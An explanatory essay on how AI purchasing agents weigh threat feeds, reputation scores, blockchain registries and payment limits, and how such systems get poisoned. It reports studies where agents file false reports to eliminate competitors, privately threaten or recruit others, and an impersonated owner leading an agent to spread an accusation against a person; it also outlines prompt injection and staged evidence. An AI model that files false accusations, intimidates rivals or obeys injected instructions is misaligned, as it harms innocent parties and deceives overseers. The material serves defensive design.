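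This is the usual problem with costs that fall on outsiders. In the environmental model of *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource*, private decision-makers invest more than would be best for society. The purchasing company may not even know the cost it imposes. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) similarly notes that governments that block internet traffic may be unable to evaluate the damage to legitimate users, and suggests counting the people affected as a rough substitute. An operator could at least record how many suppliers its agents refuse because of a listing, and how much each lost sale was worth. The supplier's loss could be far larger if many agents make the same mistake at once.

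Outsiders can also lose when the agent buys. If the supplier is a thief, the company's customers lose their passwords, and the company may not compensate them fully. If their uncompensated loss is another 100, the threshold that counts everyone's losses falls from 23% to 13%, and a single listing again justifies refusing if no check is available. Ignoring the supplier's loss makes agents block too much, but an operator who counts it and ignores the customers' loss may block too little.

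### Unknown inputs, adaptive attackers and misjudged stakes

An operator often needs only a rough range for the share of agents that are harmful. No one has measured that share, and even Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective. With losses of 10 and 100 and the feed described above, refusing on a single listing is better than buying if more than about one agent in 1,800 is harmful. An operator who thinks the figure is between one in 200 and one in 1,000 can refuse without knowing it more precisely. If the range includes one in 1,800, the choice is close, and even a fairly expensive check may be worth buying.

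The feed's error rates are harder to estimate once an agent starts blocking suppliers, so the company could investigate a random sample of those listed, including some that its rule would normally block.

Attackers will also adapt to the feed. If harmful agents learn to avoid detection and the feed catches only 45% of them, the probability that a listed supplier is harmful falls to about 8%, just below the 9% threshold. The agent should then stop blocking on that feed alone, even though the feed is no more likely than before to list a harmless supplier. An attacker could also start with a harmless-looking trial that puts only 5 at risk. The threshold would then be 67%, so the agent would go ahead despite the listing, and the attacker could ask for a little more access each time. Operators can respond by regularly re-estimating the feed's accuracy and by having the agent repeat the calculation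 whenever the supplier asks for more access, counting everything the supplier could then reach.

The agent may also misjudge what is at stake. If it values a password theft at 10 instead of 100, its threshold rises to 50%, and it buys from the listed supplier. Agents often miss facts that matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. A purchasing agent could ask a supplier about prices and uptime but never about who can read the stored passwords.

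One reply is to have the operator estimate the stakes instead of the agent, by setting *L* and *B* in advance for each kind of access. Ordinary code can then do the calculation. The operator can also set fixed limits that apply regardless of the result. For example, the agent might be free to pause a purchase or choose another supplier for a new purchase, but need approval before it gives a listed supplier real passwords, deletes a current supplier's accounts or passes on an accusation.

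Fixed limits will sometimes be wrong because they ignore details that the calculation includes. They also take up people's attention. If every match with the feed in this example required approval, about 85% of the requests would concern harmless agents. Axelsson expected security staff who received mostly false alarms to soon learn to ignore all of them, and a manager who sees mostly false accusations may similarly start approving every purchase without reading the entry. Operators should therefore require approval only for the few actions that would be very hard or impossible to undo.

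## How agents' reports become reputation scores

A feed entry gives the purchasing agent one accusation and no information about the supplier's other customers. A reputation score combines ratings from many agents, so one false report should have little effect. This works only while most ratings are honest and new ones keep arriving.

### The Beta model in Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, an online service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. An agent looks up a score before an interaction and submits a rating afterwards, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. The agent gives its rating a weight of 1 if it used what it is rating, or 0.5 if it only inspected it.

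Cairn uses the Beta model, a standard way of estimating a success rate from limited evidence. It keeps two totals for each agent, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Both start at 1, as if the agent had already succeeded once and failed once. These starting values are called priors, and they give an unrated agent a score of 0.5. The calculation has four steps:

1. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *ws* to α and *w*(1 − *s*) to β.
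2. The average is μ = α / (α + β).
3. The amount of evidence is *n* = α + β − 2, and the confidence is *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3).
4. The score is *c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2.

The last step, called shrinkage, keeps the score near 0.5 when there is little evidence. Suppose the sign-in supplier's agent is new, and another customer's agent gives it a full-weight rating of 0. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so the average is 1/3. The confidence is 1/4, and the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458 (1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2). Ten such ratings would lower it to 0.18.

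Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, because services change and old experience becomes a poor guide. If nobody rates the supplier's agent again, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.28 after three days and to 0.48 after twelve. This lets a supplier that has repaired a fault recover its reputation, but it also lets a thief do so by waiting two weeks. A stored copy of the score doesn't update as ratings lose weight, so Chard and colleagues advise agents to look up the score again just before acting.

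Fast decay also holds down the scores of small suppliers. A supplier with one customer a day never scores above about 0.72, even if every customer gives it a perfect rating. With a hundred such customers a day, it would score 0.99. An operator who required a score of 0.8 would therefore refuse the small supplier however good it was.

The score estimates how often an agent does well, but gives little information about how badly it can fail. A supplier with 20 recent perfect ratings scores 0.90. If the next customer catches it stealing passwords and rates it 0, the score falls to 0.86. So an operator can't use a reputation score as the probability of harm that the blocking threshold requires. Cairn also stores raters' written reasons and separate ratings for seven qualities, including safety, and a purchasing agent would learn more about a theft from those.

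### Tests against dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues tested the model in simulations. In each interaction, an agent chose another agent, received a right or wrong answer from it and submitted a rating. They averaged the results over 100 runs and used slightly stronger shrinkage than in the example above (5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula). The agents behaved in six ways.

| Type of agent | Its answers | Its ratings of others |
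|---|---|---|
| Honest | Right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Right some of the time | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its allies | 1 for allies, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then wrong | Truthful |

Faulty agents' final scores differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. The model detected 95% of camouflaged agents before the simulation ended. It also detected colluders while they were a minority, but detection fell sharply once they no longer were.

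Slander had a similar tipping point. Slanderers caused almost no false positives while they were clearly outnumbered, but as they approached half of the agents, nearly every honest agent got a bad score. This happens because the scores are averages. If honest agents give a good supplier 1 and slanderers give it 0, its average is the share of ratings that come from honest agents, which drops below 0.5 when slanderers submit more than half.

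The simulated slanderers attacked everyone, but a competitor targeting one supplier would need to outnumber only that supplier's honest raters. Five false ratings of 0, submitted together, would lower the score of the supplier with one satisfied customer a day from 0.72 to just under 0.5, even if every other agent in the market were honest. Weighting reporters by their past accuracy could make such an attack harder.

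### Why total refusal destroys evidence

The most useful of these simulations for blocking decisions varied how agents chose partners. Chard and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the scores identified persistent liars. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that are liars with the share of liars that get flagged, and a perfect result is 1. When agents chose partners at random, F1 was 1.00. When they chose in proportion to the scores, so that low-rated agents got less business but still got some, it was 0.94. When they refused every agent with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2, it was 0.07.

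Reputation scores depend on new ratings, which require new interactions. Under the strict rule, agents stopped sending requests to a liar after it gave a few wrong answers, so they never gathered enough evidence to confirm that it was a liar. The evidence they already had then counted for less over time.

The strict rule also stopped agents from dealing with the liars, so they weren't left exposed despite the F1 of 0.07. But the scores no longer distinguished liars from agents that nobody had tried, which makes them much less useful to anyone who applies a different rule.

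The same thing can happen to an honest agent. Suppose the only rating of the sign-in supplier's agent is a false 0. As the rating fades, the score rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it, while the confidence falls towards zero. Agents that apply the strict rule would refuse the supplier indefinitely, so it could never earn the good ratings that would clear it. If the supplier kept some business, good ratings from a few satisfied customers would soon outweigh the false one.

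Someone therefore has to keep dealing with low-rated agents where any loss would be tolerable, for example in trials with dummy accounts, although a camouflaged agent would pass such trials. Each purchasing company gains little from running trials that mostly benefit others, so the publisher or the supplier may have to pay for them.

### What the ratings measure in practice

Cairn's software can also rate services automatically. After the coding agent Claude Code uses a tool, a small model reads the request and part of the result, then writes the rating. A malicious tool could try to raise its rating through prompt injection. The model's instructions therefore require a rating of 0 for any content that tries to give it orders, but the model may not follow them if that content has already misled it.

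Chard and colleagues tested whether such ratings distinguish good agents from bad ones by having the model Gemma-4-31B rate about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. The averages had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03). Claude Sonnet's ratings of 3,306 of the comments correlated strongly with Gemma's (0.85), although the two models differed more on middling comments.

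Two models can share a mistake, however, and the study had no independent record of which agents were trustworthy. The low-rated agents' usual faults were low effort and self-promotion, and Gemma found only 18 attempts to inject instructions among 14,966 ratings. A purchasing agent that refused to deal with the lowest-rated 10% would therefore mostly exclude agents that write poor comments.

Bad records are also harder to find than good ones. Agents can search Cairn by describing a task, and the researchers ran 894 test searches over 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source that an agent had used for the task appeared in the first five results 65% of the time. This rate was 34% for tools and sources with mostly negative ratings and 72% for the rest.

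### Open registries on blockchains

ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping records about agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. It defines three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a token that links to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good record along with its name.
- The **reputation registry** stores feedback, which consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime". An agent's owner and authorised operators may not rate it, but any other account may.
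- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and feedback records on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no validation registry in operation. The identity registries contained 173,473 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service.

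ERC-8004 has no official score. Readers decide which feedback to include, and the registry can return a plain average of it. The standard's designers warn that averaging over all reviewers invites fake feedback, and they expect other services to build better scores. Those services would have to work with inconsistent feedback. Some reviewers record dollars of revenue, others record a yes or no, and feedback labeled "review" uses both 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales.

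The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, while Cairn accepts only numbers from 0 to 1. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single record of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more top rating would raise the median agent's average above 90, because most agents have so few ratings.

Fabricating or destroying a typical agent's reputation therefore costs no more than the fee for one record. Xiong and colleagues put the median fee at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received only about 70 cents, so there was little to steal yet. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

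Reviewers rarely gave evidence that they had been customers. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that agents there normally use for automatic payments.

### How the study flagged coordinated reviewers

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. When several reviewers' accounts traced back to the same origin, they flagged those reviewers as possible Sybil identities, meaning accounts that one party controls but that pose as independent. They matched origins across the three blockchains and excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

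| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents that had other feedback, removing the flagged reviewers' feedback lowered the median affected agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

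Shared funding is only indirect evidence of coordination. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. That account usually isn't a smart contract, so excluding smart contracts wouldn't remove it, and Xiong and colleagues mention no separate exclusion for exchanges. Following the chains further back could also connect people whose friends used the same exchange. The method can miss real coordination too, since a careful attacker would fund each account from a different source. The researchers had no confirmed cases, so they couldn't measure either kind of error.

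The reviewers' behaviour supports some of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce that pattern. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. Because a contract funded these accounts, the method probably didn't flag them.

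The few records with proof of payment are harder to interpret. On Base, 713 of 770 came from flagged reviewers, almost exactly the same proportion as for feedback without proof. The researchers conclude that a reviewer's claim of payment is weak evidence, because the registry doesn't verify it. But 668 of the 770 records refer to payments that did reach a shared escrow account, so at least 611 of the flagged records refer to real transfers. Some reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied someone else's receipt. Others may have been genuine customers whom the method wrongly flagged.

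The percentages are therefore better treated as estimates of how many reviewers may not be independent than as counts of fraudsters. The distinction hardly affects a purchasing agent on BNB Smart Chain, because one group wrote most of the feedback there. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback, so wrong flags could change the result considerably.

Agents' scores on different blockchains were also nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 among 159 agents that had feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If both scores measured the same agent's quality, they should agree at least somewhat.

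### Returning under a new name

Even a perfectly accurate score deters cheating only if a cheating agent can't easily abandon it. In Cairn, an agent with a score of 0.18 could wait about two weeks for it to recover, or register a new name and start at 0.5 immediately. Bad scores therefore mostly affect agents that can't or won't change their names, including honest agents whose customers know them by name.

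The model in *Tempting the Agent* assumes by default that an agent earns a 6% fee on the business it handles and could steal 70% of that business. If the agent handles 100 units per period and values income in the next period at 95% of the same income now, its honest fees are worth 120 in total. A single theft of 70 therefore isn't worthwhile if it ends the agent's career.

Suppose new names are free and, for simplicity, each name attracts a constant amount of business. If the agent steals once and then works honestly under a new name, it profits from the theft when the new name attracts more than 44% of the old name's business. If it steals again in every period under another new name, it profits when each new name attracts more than about 4%.

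One response is to treat newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. A thief who changes names has to go through this again, but every honest newcomer has to go through it too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large market where traders meet at random, can change identity and sometimes make mistakes. A purchasing agent that gives unknown suppliers only small jobs follows this convention. Cairn's starting score of 0.5 makes the convention easier to follow if agents treat the score as "no information" and not as moderate approval.

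Alternatively, charging an entry fee lets agents trust newcomers from the start. But Friedman and Resnick note that fees also exclude participants who would earn too little to recover them. A small supplier could be excluded this way.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats has a similar effect. Suppose the agent in the example must deposit 30% of the business it handles, and tying up the money costs 2.5% of the deposit per period. Theft followed by honest work is then profitable only if the new name attracts more than 65% of the old business. For repeated theft, the deposit raises this threshold only from about 4% to 9%, so free new names remain a serious problem. In *Tempting the Agent*, a larger deposit also makes honest agents put less effort into quality, because additional business becomes less profitable.

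In the model, an agent that cheats always loses its deposit. In practice, someone would have to decide whether the sign-in supplier's agent copied passwords, and the supplier could then lose money as well as customers over a false accusation. A deposit based on payments would also be far too small for a cheap sign-in service.

A durable identity stops an agent that cheats from starting afresh, but deterrence also requires that the agent lose most of its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* reports numerical results in which forcing agents to restart from almost nothing generally deterred cheating better than letting them continue under a damaged name, because a damaged name keeps part of its long record. The supplier whose Cairn score fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 after a theft kept most of its reputation in this way. Tying the name to a registered company adds legal liability, which doesn't fade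 as ratings do.

Friedman and Resnick also describe free pseudonyms that their holders cannot replace. Standard encryption could provide these without publishing anyone's real name. But a widely trusted issuer would have to make sure that each company got only one, and agents still lack such an issuer.

### Limiting the money at risk

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose a payment system that limits how much money can reach dishonest suppliers without first identifying them. Agents form a network of links, each with a capacity, the amount that one agent is willing to risk on another. Suppose the purchasing agent extends $50 of trust to an accounting agent, which extends $20 to the sign-in supplier. The purchasing agent can then pay the supplier up to $20. The money goes straight to the supplier, and the system reserves the same amount of capacity on both links until the purchasing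 agent gives feedback:

- Good feedback frees the capacity and creates a direct link to the supplier, with a capacity equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, only frees the capacity.
- Bad feedback permanently removes it.

Creating fake identities doesn't raise the limit. Every payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one needs capacity on a link that an honest agent extended to the dishonest group. If those links total $20, the group can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at one time. The limit held when Zhang and colleagues tested it with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler rules, which based payments on the total amount of positive feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

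The guarantee holds only if the blockchain is secure, the accounts that provide the first links (called TrustRoots) are honest, and honest buyers give their feedback before the deadline. A new supplier can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity.

The limit also caps only the money at risk at one moment, not total losses over time. If the supplier delivers good service for the first $20, the direct link raises the purchasing agent's limit for that supplier to $40, and a satisfactory $40 payment would raise it to $80. A patient thief could therefore build up a large limit before stealing. If a buyer notices a fraud only after the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the thief can repeat the fraud.

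The limit may be too tight for honest agents. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions, and 44% of the sampled payments were impossible because the links had too little capacity. With the most generous settings, the system approved half of all payments. It approved nearly all payments in larger and denser artificial networks, which the researchers expect a mature market to resemble. The blockchain fee for the simplest payments would be about 4 to 21 cents.

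A malicious buyer can still destroy capacity between honest agents by giving bad feedback on good service. If paths are limited to six links, it can destroy capacity worth up to five times what it has paid honest agents. It can also temporarily block other payments by withholding feedback until the deadline. Unlike a reviewer on ERC-8004, the buyer has to make real payments to honest suppliers before it can destroy this capacity.

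AgentValve might limit the sign-in supplier to $20 and still leave every customer's password exposed. An operator could limit access in the same way by adding a few hundred real accounts at a time. But unlike a payment, which ends, the supplier's access to each added account continues, so it could steal more after each step.

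## False reports and poisoned feeds

Payment limits protect a buyer from a dishonest supplier, but a supplier also needs protection from dishonest reporters. A competitor that got the sign-in supplier's agent listed could win its customers without offering a better service. Poisoning means deliberately getting false entries into a feed, or corrupting true ones. It is harder to prevent than honest error because the attacker can study the publisher's rules and write a report that satisfies them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore follows a principle from cryptography in assuming that attackers know how the system works. This assumption holds for MoltThreats, since PromptIntel publishes the required report fields and the expected confidence values.

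### How false entries get in, and what stops them

| Method | Example | Main defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | A competitor reports a theft that never happened | Check the report, and track how often each reporter is right | A lie from a reporter with a good record |
| Sybil reporters | The competitor repeats the charge under 20 names | Count people or companies instead of accounts | Real companies that collude |
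| Staged evidence | The competitor tricks the supplier's agent into misbehaving, then reports it | Obtain the full record of the exchange from both sides | A trick that left no trace in those records |
| Compromised or self-interested publisher | Someone who controls the feed adds a false entry or removes a true one | Compare with an independent source | An error that both sources share |
| Instructions in the text | An advisory's description gives the reading agent orders | Let code read fixed fields, and keep free text away from the model | False information in the fixed fields |

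A publisher can investigate an accusation before publishing it and track each reporter's accuracy. An attacker could respond by filing true reports until it has a good record, then relying on that record to get one important false report accepted.

Readers can also weigh sources. *AuthRank* (2025) tests a method that scores a source's credibility before a language model uses it to answer questions about hacking groups. In each of five small tests, ten planted passages were meant to drown out the truth about a known group. In one, the passages falsely linked Cozy Bear to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia instead. Most of the other tests had similar results. Five tests are too few to show how reliable the method is. It also favours well-known sources, so a small customer that really had lost its passwords to the sign-in supplier would start with little credibility.

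Sybil reporters can defeat any rule that counts accounts, much as slanderers overwhelmed Cairn's scores. Xiong and colleagues found that 81% of rated agents on Ethereum with a valid file listing a service had feedback from suspected Sybil reviewers. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, about 88 agents per person. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a publisher that counts those agents' reports as independent could mistake one person's opinion for a consensus.

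Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent's identity to a verified person, so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all come from the same source. They acknowledge that such checks, which usually rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to scale. The checks could also discourage honest reporters who fear retaliation, unless the publisher can confirm that each reporter is unique without learning their identity.

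An attacker can also use many identities to bury true reports. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) calls flooding a sharing platform with bogus warnings a "Denial-of-Intelligence" attack. MoltThreats limits an agent to five reports an hour, but an attacker with 100 agents could file 500 an hour. Human maintainers would have to read through all of these to find the few true reports.

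Staged evidence is harder to recognise because the record may be genuine. Suppose a competitor poses as a customer and sends a supplier's agent a document containing a hidden instruction to copy a password. The agent does so, and the competitor reports it with an authentic log of the copying. A publisher that sees only the end of the exchange would confirm the theft. To detect the staging, it would need the whole exchange, including the document, and the supplier's own records in case the competitor left something out.

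A publisher may benefit from listing some suppliers and not others. One that also sells security reviews might be quicker to list suppliers that don't buy them, or might leave out its own customers. An omission is harder to notice than a false entry, because the supplier has no reason to complain. Comparing the feed with a second one could reveal either problem, although security companies sometimes copy each other's detections.

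A publisher that attackers have taken over becomes more dangerous as its subscribers automate more of their response. For example, AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* is an advisory about web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscribers receive it automatically, and software on their machines runs its check. Anyone who took over such a service might be able to change what every subscriber's software looks for. Operators can limit the damage by deciding in advance which actions a feed may trigger, whatever an entry recommends.

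The last method in the table is prompt injection, which works even if the entry's accusation is true. Reid and colleagues advise agents to treat the output of remote tools as untrusted, and to strip out or quarantine anything that looks like an instruction. That advice is hard to apply to MoltThreats, because its recommendation field is meant to contain an instruction. If the format permitted only a short list of actions, code could read the recommendation and discard any other text.

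### What a signature leaves open

As with ClawSec's feed, a signature shows where an entry came from but not whether it is true, so it doesn't help against most of the methods above. The same limit applies to the signed tool releases that Reid and colleagues suggest. If attackers stole the signing key, or took over an account that can submit entries for signing, their entries would pass the signature check.

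An old copy also keeps its valid signature. Suppose the publisher withdraws the entry against the sign-in supplier on Tuesday. Anyone who can intercept downloads could keep serving Monday's copy, and readers would accept it unless their software also checked a signed date. A publisher could also sign two versions and send them to different readers. Both signatures would be valid, so the readers wouldn't know the versions differed unless they compared copies.

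Signing makes it harder for a publisher to deny that it issued an entry. This could help a supplier that later complains, but only after the entry has caused harm.

### What agents do when they can report competitors

Reporters who compete with the agents they report have the clearest motive to lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what AI agents do in that position. They built three simulated environments, each of which ran for 15 rounds:

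- In the marketing environment, agents advertised products on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishing environment, agents shared a lake whose fish population could collapse if they took too many.

The agents received rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report others for breaking them. In the first experiment, any report immediately removed the accused agent, without a check on whether the report was true, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

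Half of the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by fine-tuning a model, Qwen3-Next, on bad advice and insecure code. This training had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting, and the agents were instructed to follow the rules. The good agents had the same amount of fine-tuning, on good advice and secure code, so fine-tuning alone can't explain a difference between the two groups. Other bad agents had no special training but received aggressive instructions. The mildest instructions were to win at all costs, with no mention of the reporting system, and the most explicit were to use that system as a weapon.

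In the marketing and chatbot environments, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents, although they had not been trained to. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor. In rare cases, bad agents used private messages to threaten competitors or recruit other agents to file reports.

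The same fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was because the agents' incentives differed. An advertiser benefits when any competitor disappears, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent benefits most when the greediest ones disappear, and those are the ones breaking the rules. The market for sign-in services is more like advertising. A publisher should therefore be more suspicious of a report from a supplier's competitor than of one from a customer, although a competitor could pose as a customer.

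In the marketing and chatbot environments, agents told only to win filed somewhat more false reports than good agents, but they matched the fine-tuned agents only when given hints about abusing the reporting system. In the fishing environment, even the mildest aggressive instruction led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern after the same fine-tuning, so it isn't unique to Qwen. The number of competitors made no clear difference. In the marketing environment, bad agents fine-tuned on 20,000 examples filed more false reports than those fine-tuned on 10,000, while good agents filed more accurate ones.

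### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding what to do with a report:

1. Naive, the mechanism in the first experiment, removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. Checked has a small model read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's explanation. It removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. Backfire uses the same check, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
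4. RepVote gives each reporter a weight based on its record, and uses the weights to decide when to check.
5. EscRepVote does the same, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

In RepVote, a reporter with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has the weight

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

This is the same Beta model that Cairn uses for its averages, with different starting values. A new reporter has a weight of 2/3, as if it had already been right twice and wrong once. Each report adds the reporter's weight to a suspicion total for the accused agent. The check runs when the total reaches 2/3, so a new reporter can trigger it alone. The mechanism then resets the total to zero and adds the result to the record of every reporter that contributed.

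EscRepVote replaces *f* with a penalty that grows:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2).

With *k* = 3, the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine.

Suppose a competitor of the sign-in supplier has filed three valid reports and two false ones. Under RepVote its weight is 5/8, or 0.625. Under EscRepVote the two false reports count as nine, so its weight is 5/15, or 0.333. The competitor can no longer trigger a check alone under either rule. One more valid report would bring its weight back to 2/3 under RepVote, but that would take 15 under EscRepVote.

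This difference matters because an attacker can file true reports to offset the weight it loses by filing false ones. Ye and Steinhardt calculate how many false reports an agent can file without its weight falling below 2/3. Out of 300 reports, up to 100 could be false under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

### Where punishing mistaken reporters backfires

The researchers tested every mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of bad agents. They scored each mechanism by comparing the share of rule-breaking agents it removed during a run with the share of innocent agents it removed. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The middle three columns show the scores with fine-tuned bad agents.

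| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

Checked, which checks reports before acting on them, scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings, even though its checking model was tiny by current standards. In the other setting, the two scored the same to two decimal places.

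Backfire, which removes an agent when the checker rejects its report, ranked first most often. It ranked first in all five settings where agents had hints or instructions to abuse the reporting system, because each false report could remove the agent that filed it. But it also removes good agents that file mistaken reports or whose true reports the checker rejects. With fine-tuned bad agents in the chatbot environment, it did worse than random removal. In the marketing environment with agents told only to win, it removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many innocent agents, and scored lower than Naive.

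A real publisher that punished every unconfirmed report would probably do more harm than Backfire did. The simulated checker could read what the accused agent had done. A publisher usually can't see the exchange in which the sign-in supplier's agent allegedly copied passwords, so it would fail to confirm many true reports, and honest customers would soon stop reporting. It would be safer to punish reporters only when the publisher can show they lied deliberately, and otherwise just reduce their influence.

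EscRepVote does only the latter, and it was the most consistent mechanism. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. It also used less computing power for checks than Checked did in eight settings, though it used 71% more in one. Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt varied *k* in the chatbot environment with agents told only to win, the score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance, since they ran each version only four times.

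### What the simulation leaves out

EscRepVote has a weakness that would not show up in 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt prove that any reporter whose reports are false at a steady rate, however low, eventually loses all its weight. They present this as protection against attackers, but honest mistakes reduce a reporter's weight in the same way. A careful security company that is wrong in 5% of its reports would have a weight of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. It would then have less influence than a newcomer, purely because it had reported so much. A publisher could avoid this by judging reporters only on recent reports, but a patient attacker could then wait for its lies to stop counting.

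The simulation also doesn't let an agent return under a new name. The competitor with a weight of 0.333 would do better to register again and start at 0.667. Each new name could trigger another check of the supplier, giving the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly confirmed 2% of false accusations and the checks were independent, 50 new names would have about a 64% chance of getting the supplier removed. Escalating penalties therefore work only if identities are hard to replace. A publisher could also refuse to recheck the same charge without new evidence.

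Some of the measurements are uncertain too. The study used a language model to label which agents had broken the rules. The labels matched those of a more expensive model for 81% to 89% of agents, but they tended to miss violations, so some reports counted as false may have been true. An attacker could also try to mislead the checking model, for example through the explanation in its report. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test this.

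In most markets, far fewer than half of the agents are likely to be malicious. Fewer agents would then file false reports, but there would also be fewer true accusations to outnumber them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that publishers could temporarily suspend an accused agent or limit how much it can do, rather than permanently remove it. This would make a wrong decision less harmful but also weaken the deterrent.

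### Warnings and slander among agents with real accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers tried for two weeks to mislead a group of agents that ran on OpenClaw and had working email and chat accounts. In two of the cases, agents passed on accusations, each against a person rather than another agent.

A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, after their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Nobody had told them to compare their experiences, but Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us", starting with a legitimate conversation and then asking to see and move files. Mira asked their owner how cautious to be and agreed to refuse further file requests from the researcher.

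Mira had reason to trust this warning because Doug had received the request directly and described it in enough detail for Mira to compare it with its own experience. A mistake would also have done the researcher little harm, since Mira stopped complying with only one kind of request and did not cut off all contact.

In the second case, which went badly, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, using a trick from an earlier test. In that test, Ash had noticed when someone took the owner's display name in an existing channel, because the account's permanent ID didn't match, but it accepted the name without checking in a new private channel. The supposed owner now told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews, and that Ash should warn as many people as possible. The man was presumably invented, since his name means "Haman the wicked"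 in Hebrew, after the villain of the Book of Esther.

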